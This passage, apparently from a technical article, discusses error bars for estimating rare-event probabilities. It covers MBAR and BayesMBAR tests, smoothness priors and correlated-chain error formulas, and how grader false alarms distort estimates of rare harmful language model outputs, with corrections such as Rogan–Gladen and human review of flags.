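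With two distributions, MBAR reduces to a method that Charles Bennett published in 1976. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains the "acceptance ratio" in MBAR's name. If a Markov chain proposed to switch samples from one distribution to the other, the ratio of the two normalizing constants would equal the ratio of the average acceptance probabilities in the two directions.

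Ding turns the likelihood into a Bayesian model by putting a prior on the log constants. With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so its peak is the ordinary MBAR estimate and its spread gives an error bar. For two distributions, only one ratio is unknown, and Ding computes the posterior by numerical integration. For more than two, Ding samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the slope of the log posterior to propose long moves that are rarely rejected. The sampling is easy because this posterior has a single peak.

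### Tests with known errors

Ding's simplest test uses two harmonic oscillators, whose positions follow normal distributions. The distributions hardly overlap, because their centres are 1 apart and their standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.17. Ding drew n independent samples from each, estimated the log of the ratio of their normalizing constants, and repeated the experiment 100 times. Ding took the standard deviation of the 100 estimates as the true error and compared it with each method's average error estimate.

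| Samples per distribution | True standard deviation | Bayesian | Asymptotic | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.29 | 4.08 | 39.24 | 1.53 |
| 48 | 1.26 | 1.90 | 2.92 | 1.11 |
| 99 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.64 | 0.96 |
| 304 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With ten samples per distribution, estimates of the ratio were typically wrong by a factor of about 10. The bootstrap estimated this factor at under 5, the Bayesian method at about 60, and the asymptotic formula at about 10¹⁷. With 5,000 samples, all three correctly estimated an error of about 20%.

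The differences come from the lack of overlap. Let O be the average probability, over samples from one distribution, that the formula above assigns them to the other. This is the overlap that Dorman and colleagues check, and it can be at most 0.5 for two equal samples. For two distributions with n independent samples each, the usual asymptotic formula becomes

standard error of log(Z₁/Z₂) ≈ √((1/O − 2)/n)

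When O is small, this is about 1/√(nO), so nO plays the same role as the expected number of hits, np, in direct sampling. The errors at n = 5,000 imply that O is about 0.005 for the two oscillators. Ten samples from each give nO = 0.05, while 5,000 give nO = 25, which is close to the usual target of 30 hits.

The bootstrap error is too small at n = 10 for much the same reason as after a test with no hits. Most experiments produce no samples from the region between the two distributions, and resampling cannot add any. The asymptotic formula instead gives an error that is too large. It estimates the overlap O from the same samples, and when none of them lie in that region, the estimate is nearly zero and the standard error becomes very large.

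The Bayesian error stays moderate because the labels still rule out extreme ratios. With ten typical samples from each oscillator, any ratio between about 1/300 and 1,600 makes the true labels nearly certain, and ratios well outside that range make some of them very improbable. The posterior is therefore roughly flat over a range about 13 wide on the log scale. A flat distribution of that width has a standard deviation of 3.8, close to Ding's average of 4.08. Ding considers a moderate overestimate safer than an underestimate because an underestimate might lead a researcher to stop sampling too early. The tests compare standard deviations but do not measure how often a 95% credible interval contains the true value.

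A test with three oscillators gave similar results. For the pair furthest apart, with ten samples from each distribution, the true standard deviation was 2.79, and the average estimates were 4.63 (Bayesian), 28.27 (asymptotic) and 2.02 (bootstrap).

Ding also tested a realistic problem, the free energy of dissolving phenol in water, using nine distributions that gradually switch off the interaction between the phenol and the water. With five samples from each, the true standard deviation was 2.65, and the estimates were 2.89, 4.48 and 2.33 in the same order. With 75 samples from each, all three methods were within 6% of the true value of 0.69. Even with five samples, the bootstrap was much less misleading than it had been for the oscillators.

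When distributions overlap well, the Bayesian error can be too large. The likelihood treats the labels as random, although the experimenter fixed the number of samples from each distribution. The −2 in the asymptotic formula corrects for this, but the posterior does not, so its standard deviation in large samples is about 1/√(nO). In the two-distribution example with Z = 2, the overlap is 0.33, and the posterior gives a relative error in Z of 5.5%, while estimates from repeated experiments would vary by only 3.2%. At an overlap of 0.03, the minimum that Dorman and colleagues accept between neighbours, the Bayesian error is only about 3% too large.

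### What a smoothness prior gains

If log Z changes gradually with the bias, then samples at one bias also provide information about the constants at nearby ones. Ding's second prior uses this by treating log Z as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The values at any set of biases have a joint normal distribution, and the covariance between the values at λ and λ′ is

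σ² exp(−(λ − λ′)² / (2l²))

where σ controls how far the curve strays from its average level and l controls how quickly it can bend. Ding chooses both by maximising the probability of the observed labels, averaged over the prior.

In the phenol test with five samples per distribution, this prior reduced the root-mean-square error from 2.75 to 2.18, or from a factor of about 16 to 9. Without the prior, reaching the same accuracy would have taken nine or ten samples per distribution. The gain shrank to 9% with 25 samples. With 75, the prior made the estimate slightly worse, raising the error from 0.69 to 0.75.

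The prior reduces variance but can add bias. With 25 samples, the average error was −0.03 under the uniform prior and 0.43 under the smooth one. An average error of 0.43 corresponds to a bias of a factor of about 1.5. Ding reports the accuracy of the estimates under the smooth prior but not whether their error bars are the right size.

Related work suggests that those error bars may be too narrow. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Free Energy Calculations by Generalized Hierarchical Bayesian Inference*, Skorna, Gottfried and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian processes to estimate the free energy of a small protein fragment at different distances from a cell membrane. They varied the number of biased simulations, from 3 to 25, and their length. When they fixed σ and l in advance, the reported standard deviation stayed between 8.3 and 9.2 kJ/mol however much data they used, even though the actual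 error fell. Choosing the best-fitting values, as Ding does, made the error bars respond to the data. But with little data, these error bars were on average about 18% narrower than those from averaging over all plausible values.

### A central limit theorem for correlated chains

Like the usual asymptotic formula, BayesMBAR assumes independent samples, so the analyst has to thin correlated chains first. *Accurate absolute free energies for ligand–protein binding based on non-equilibrium approaches* reports that thinning sometimes left only a few points to analyse. The researchers therefore kept all their samples, but the resulting error estimates appeared to be too small.

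Li and colleagues avoid thinning by including the correlation in the error formula. They measure it by the autocorrelation time τ, the number of steps in a chain that reduce the error as much as one independent sample:

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Here ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. The variance of a chain's average is τ times what it would be for the same number of independent samples. If ρₖ = 0.99ᵏ, then τ is 199, so 36,000 steps are equivalent to about 180 independent samples.

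The theorem starts from the fact that the MBAR equations are made up of averages over the chains. In long chains, each average is approximately normal, with a variance that depends on its autocorrelation time. Li and colleagues replace the equations with a linear approximation near the true solution, which converts errors in the averages into errors in the estimated constants. They then do the same for quantities calculated from the constants, such as event probabilities. If the chains for different distributions are independent, the result is a sum with one term for each distribution:

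variance of the estimate ≈ Σₖ (Nₖ/N²) × τₖ × Varₖ(χ)

The function χ(x) measures how much a sample at x shifts the estimate, and Varₖ(χ) is its variance under distribution k. A large term identifies the distribution that contributes most of the error. It can come from a slow chain or from samples with very uneven influence.

Li and colleagues first tested the formula on the free energy of dissolving methane in water, with 21 distributions and 1,000 samples from each. The formula gave a standard deviation of 0.0216 kcal/mol, compared with 0.0225 for the estimates from 20 independent repeats. Both correspond to an error of about 4% in the ratio of the constants. The distributions' contributions varied by a factor of more than 100, so extra sampling would help far more in some than in others.

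The second test was closer to estimating an event probability. Li and colleagues estimated how much more often a small molecule, alanine dipeptide, takes one shape than another, using 900 distributions, each concentrated near chosen values of two of the molecule's angles. The formula gave a standard deviation of 0.0308 kcal/mol, but the standard deviation across 15 repeats was 0.1125 kcal/mol. The error in the probability ratio was therefore about 20%, whereas the formula implied 5%.

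Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of estimating the autocorrelation times. Some of the distributions forced the molecule into contorted shapes, where a steep energy barrier could split the allowed region in two. A chain seldom crosses such a barrier. If it stays on one side for most of the run, its values seem to lose their correlation quickly, and the estimated autocorrelation time τ is far too low.

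The breakdown by distribution was still useful. The largest contributions came from these contorted regions, and when Li and colleagues removed several of the distributions there, the standard deviation across repeats fell to 0.0377, even with less data. But the formula's estimate also fell, to 0.0100, so it was still nearly four times too small.

### What language models would require

As of December 2026, no published work appears to apply BayesMBAR or this central limit theorem to language models. Doing so would require accounting for correlated samples, converting normalizing constants into event probabilities, and checking whether a smoothness prior is justified.

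If τ were 360 in the TinyStories chains, keeping one step in 360 would leave 1,000 nearly independent completions per bias from ten chains. The three methods gave the same error with that many samples in the phenol test, so the Bayesian method would probably add little here. It would help more if the chains were slow and yielded perhaps a hundred independent samples per bias, but slow chains also make τ hard to estimate.

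Repetitive text could cause the same failure that the energy barriers caused for alanine dipeptide. If a stuck chain changes only the last few words, the estimate of τ would reflect how quickly those words change rather than how long the chain takes to return to ordinary stories. A reasonable compromise would be to use the theorem to decide which biases need longer runs and to compute the interval with the chain bootstrap, which does not need τ.

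BayesMBAR gives a posterior for the constants, but a developer wants one for the event probability p. Drawing constants from the posterior and recomputing the weighted estimate of p for each draw would leave out part of the error, because every draw uses the same hits. If a bin contains four independent completions of equal weight, its relative error is about 50% even when the constants are known exactly. If it contains none, every draw gives an estimate of zero.

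The errors in the hits and in the constants can also reinforce each other. In the two-distribution example, the number of completions with φ = 1 and the estimate of Z each vary by about 3% between experiments. They rise and fall together, so the estimate of p varies by about 6%. Treating the errors as independent would give 4.5%. The theorem by Li and colleagues covers this case because it treats the constants and the weighted averages jointly.

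A normalizing constant does give an upper limit on a tail probability directly. When λ is negative, every completion with a measurement of at least t contributes at least e^(−λt) times its own probability to Z(λ), so

P(φ ≥ t) ≤ Z(λ) e^(λt)

For example, if the upper credible limit on Z(−1) were 50, the probability of a readability score of 14 or more would be at most 4 × 10⁻⁵. This limit can be computed without any hits, but it may be far above the true probability, and it relies on the chains having sampled the tilted distribution properly.

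For a language model with a length limit, log Z is always smooth in the strict mathematical sense, because Z(λ) is a finite sum of exponentials. *Extrapolation of Tempered Posteriors* (2025) proves a similar result, under stated conditions, for the constants of a family of distributions used in Bayesian statistics. But the slope of log Z at a given bias is minus the average measurement there, so log Z still bends sharply wherever that average changes quickly.

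Suppose nearly all stories score 2 for readability, and one in a billion is repetitive text that scores 15. As λ goes from −1.42 to −1.76, the repetitive share of the tilted distribution rises from 10% to 90%, and the average score jumps from 3.3 to 13.7. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition, and Dorman and colleagues advise placing biases closer together near a transition. A Gaussian process with a single value of l could smooth over the transition and distort the constants on both sides of it.

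Plotting the average measurement against the bias would reveal a jump of this kind. The analyst could also leave out one bias at a time, predict its constant from the others, and compare the prediction with the ordinary MBAR estimate. The averages could also improve the prior, because Skorna and colleagues' model accepts estimates of a curve's slope as well as its height. However, both checks use only text that the chains have sampled. If no chain sampled the repetitive stories, the average score would stay near 2 even at strong biases. The curve would look smooth, and the smoothness prior would narrow the error bars around constants that were far too low.

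## When the grader's mistakes outnumber the rare event

All the error bars described so far treat the grader's labels as correct. Nobody can read ten million completions, so the grader is usually a classifier or another language model, and both make mistakes. More often than not, the developer wants to know how many completions a careful person would call harmful, and the grader only approximates that judgement. There is nothing to correct if the developer instead defines the property as whatever the grader flags. When the property is rare, even an accurate grader can produce far more false positives than true positives.

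### A narrow interval in the wrong place

Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the grader wrongly flags one harmless completion in 10,000. Ten million completions then contain about 10 hits and 1,000 false alarms. If the grader also catches every hit, it flags about 1,010 completions. Counting each flag as a hit gives an estimate of 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, with a 95% interval from 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴. The interval extends only 6% to either side of the estimate, but the estimate is about a hundred times too high. The ordinary bootstrap and the beta-binomial update give almost the same interval, because both use only the number of flags. Sampling more completions would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

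Let s be the grader's sensitivity, the share of hits it flags, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless completions it flags. False alarms outnumber correct flags whenever p, the probability of a hit, is below about a/s.

Published false-alarm rates are often far above 10⁻⁴. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language model graders on conversations between people and AI companions and found that they flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless ones. A low rate is also hard to demonstrate. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service, which flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English cases in each of three categories. Those results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful, and about one in 36,000 if one message in a million were.

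Harmless test cases are often deliberately difficult, so a grader may do better on ordinary completions. Angell and colleagues used a grader that scores responses from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request from Olmo-3-7B, and the grader flagged at least one for only 17.9% of requests. If the grader's false-alarm rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. That upper bound is still 20 times a p of 10⁻⁶.

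Importance sampling does not remove false alarms, because a weighted average of flags estimates the probability that the grader would flag a completion from the original model, correctly or not.

### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate, and derived a correction. The probability g that the grader flags a random completion is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

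g = s p + a(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (g − a) / (s − a)

Medical papers usually write the formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 − a. In the example, g is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, a is 10⁻⁴ and s is 1, so the corrected estimate is 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula has no solution if s equals a, because the grader then flags hits and harmless completions equally often.

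The correction removes the bias but not the noise. The number of flags varies by about 32 between experiments, while the hits contribute only 10. Even if the developer knew *a* exactly, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, three times p itself, and would be negative in about 37% of experiments. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that a negative prevalence is meaningless, and *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces such estimates with zero. The replacement is sensible for a single report, but it biases the estimates upward. In the example, their average would rise to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

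The developer must also estimate a, by running the grader on completions that people have confirmed to be harmless. With m₀ of these, the standard error of the estimate is about √(a/m₀). For a 95% interval to exclude zero, 1.96 times this error must be less than p, even with an unlimited number of test completions:

m₀ > 3.84 × a/p² = 3.84 × 10⁻⁴/10⁻¹² ≈ 384 million

At ten seconds per label, that is over 500 years of full-time work. The false-alarm rate must also be stable. If it were 1% higher on the test completions than on the calibration set, the corrected estimate would double.

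Errors in the sensitivity are much less serious. If s is really 0.9 and the developer assumes 1, the corrected estimate is only 10% too low. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule that the bias from a small error in s is p/(1 − p) times the bias from an equal error in a. At p = 10⁻⁶, an error in the false-alarm rate therefore biases the estimate about a million times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

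### Adding the uncertainty in the error rates

A joint bootstrap resamples the test data and the calibration data separately. In each round, the analyst draws a new set of test completions to get a flag rate, draws new sets of confirmed harmless and harmful completions to get a and s, and applies the correction. The percentiles of the corrected estimates form the interval.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a version of this method to study AI-written peer reviews. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds resampled the 82 reviewed papers, drew new error rates from binomial distributions, and used them to correct the result.

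A Bayesian analysis puts priors on p, a and s and fits all the data together:

flags among n test completions ~ Binomial(n, s p + a(1 − p))

flags among m₀ harmless completions ~ Binomial(m₀, a)

flags among m₁ harmful completions ~ Binomial(m₁, s)

The posterior no longer has a simple beta form, but software can compute it on a grid or sample from it. The posterior excludes negative values of p because the prior does.

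The table shows the results of both methods for the example, with a true p of 10⁻⁶, a sensitivity known to be 1 and uniform priors on p and a. Negative endpoints of the bootstrap intervals are shown as zero. The Bayesian column gives one-sided upper limits.

| Test completions | Harmless calibration completions | False alarms among them | Joint bootstrap, 95% interval | Bayesian 95% upper limit |
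|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 0 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 | 0 to 1.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 1 million | 100 | 0 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 400 million | 40,000 | 0 to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |

The methods differ most when the calibration set contains no false alarms, which happens for 37% of sets of 10,000. Every bootstrap resample then has a false-alarm rate of zero, so the correction subtracts nothing and the interval stays a hundred times too high. The Bayesian model still allows for a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, so its posterior covers the whole range below 10⁻⁴, but the prior on p determines where most of the probability lies. The posterior median is 6 × 10⁻⁵ with a uniform prior and 6 × 10⁻⁷ with a log-uniform prior cut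 off at 10⁻⁹.

With larger calibration sets, the two methods nearly agree. The bootstrap interval reaches zero when the excess of flags is within its own error, or approximately when

s p ≤ 1.96 √(g/n + a/m₀)

If the test and calibration sets are the same size, each needs about 770 million completions before the interval typically excludes zero. With fewer completions, the interval's upper end can still show that p is below some threshold.

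### Tests of corrected intervals

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to evaluations graded by language models. Their interval adds one invented success and one invented failure to each set of calibration counts. They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. Coverage stayed close to 95% at true rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 10,000 repetitions at each rate. On human preference votes from the website Chatbot Arena, coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models.

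The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which takes the flag rate on the large data set and subtracts the grader's average error on a small, randomly chosen set that people have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen correction in simulations with 2,000 items, about 20 to 200 human labels and true rates from 10% to 90%. The corrected 90% intervals generally contained the true rate close to 90% of the time, though the Rogan–Gladen intervals often contained it more often than that. On Chatbot Arena data, the Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference achieved nearly the stated coverage with intervals about a third as wide.

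Shen and colleagues estimate p, a and s jointly and restrict both error rates to 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels. This adds a small bias but reduces the variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also divided the data by the grader's confidence.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Its synthetic experiments used a 25% threshold, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels. The paper warns that its normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggests exact binomial bounds for such cases.

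None of these studies reports a coverage test at rates near 10⁻⁶. The lowest non-zero rate in the simulations was 5% for Lee and colleagues and 10% for Chen and colleagues.

Youden's J, a common measure of grader quality equal to s − a, can also mislead at such low rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J because corrected estimates become unstable when it is small. In the example, J is 0.9999, almost perfect, although 99% of the flags are wrong. Fiedler's warning about reusing one model's calibration for another is more relevant. On biology questions, one model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but a correction with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a bootstrap interval from 19 to 49 points behind. For a rare event, a much smaller difference in false-alarm rates would ruin the comparison.

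Better formulas cannot do much about this. According to Shen and colleagues' variance formula for the most efficient unconstrained estimators, adding unlimited grader labels to a random set of human labels reduces the variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between grader and human labels. In the example, that fraction is about p/g, or 1%, so the developer would need almost as many human labels as without a grader.

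### Reviewing every flag

If people label the flagged completions instead of random ones, the developer no longer needs to know the grader's false-alarm rate. In the example, reviewers would read 1,010 completions and confirm about 10. The exact interval for 10 hits in 10 million completions is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

Reviewers' false alarms can still inflate the count. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the 1,000 harmless completions, the count would double from 10 to 20. A stronger language model could do the first review, but if it is similar to the grader, it may well make the same mistakes, so people should check whatever it confirms.

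Reviewing only some of the flags leaves a wide interval. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 1.5 million messages from chatbot users for abuse of the chatbot. Their word patterns for identity-based hate flagged 0.010% of messages, almost the same rate as in the example. A language model reviewed 76 of these flags and judged one genuine. Zeng and colleagues combined beta distributions for the flag rate and the share of genuine flags, which gave an adjusted rate of 0.0002% (2 × 10⁻⁶). They regard this category as noise and do not interpret it. The exact interval for one genuine flag in 76 runs from 0.03% to 7%, so the adjusted rate could be anywhere from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

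Reviewing every flag perfectly still gives an estimate of s × p rather than p, because the review doesn't include hits that the grader missed. If the grader misses one hit in nine, as the service in *SITO* did with harmful English cases, dividing by the sensitivity is a small correction. The error can be much larger if the grader never recognises a certain kind of hit. A grader that caught dangerous recipes in prose but not in computer code would halve the estimate in the earlier two-recipe example, and its measured sensitivity would still look excellent if all the harmful calibration examples were in prose.

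Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case from a food-ordering agent built by their company. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. No correction could recover the true rate from zero flags. The gate missed the defects partly because it responded only to crashes and hard errors and ignored the scores of the language model that graded the conversations.

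To find missed hits, people have to read completions that the grader did not flag. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), annotators checked 5,000 conversations that an automatic validator had not selected for review. Of the 4,800 labelled non-toxic, four were toxic. That error rate, about 8 in 10,000, is small for most purposes but about 800 times a p of 10⁻⁶.

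If the sample contains no missed hits, the rule of three gives an upper limit on their rate. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with a mental-health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. They looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicide or self-harm risk and the chatbot offered no crisis resources. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that a language model had flagged but a separate safety classifier had missed, and found three such failures, or 0.015% of the total. They also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none, which gives an upper limit of 0.5%, over 30 times the rate found through flags. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁶ would take three million reviews with no failures found.

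Reviewers can use their time better by focusing on completions that the grader scored just below its threshold. Stamatis and colleagues ran their grader four times on each conversation and eventually required three flags. They found no failures among 318 conversations with only one or two flags. This check works if missed hits tend to have borderline scores, but it will not find hits that the grader scores far below the threshold.
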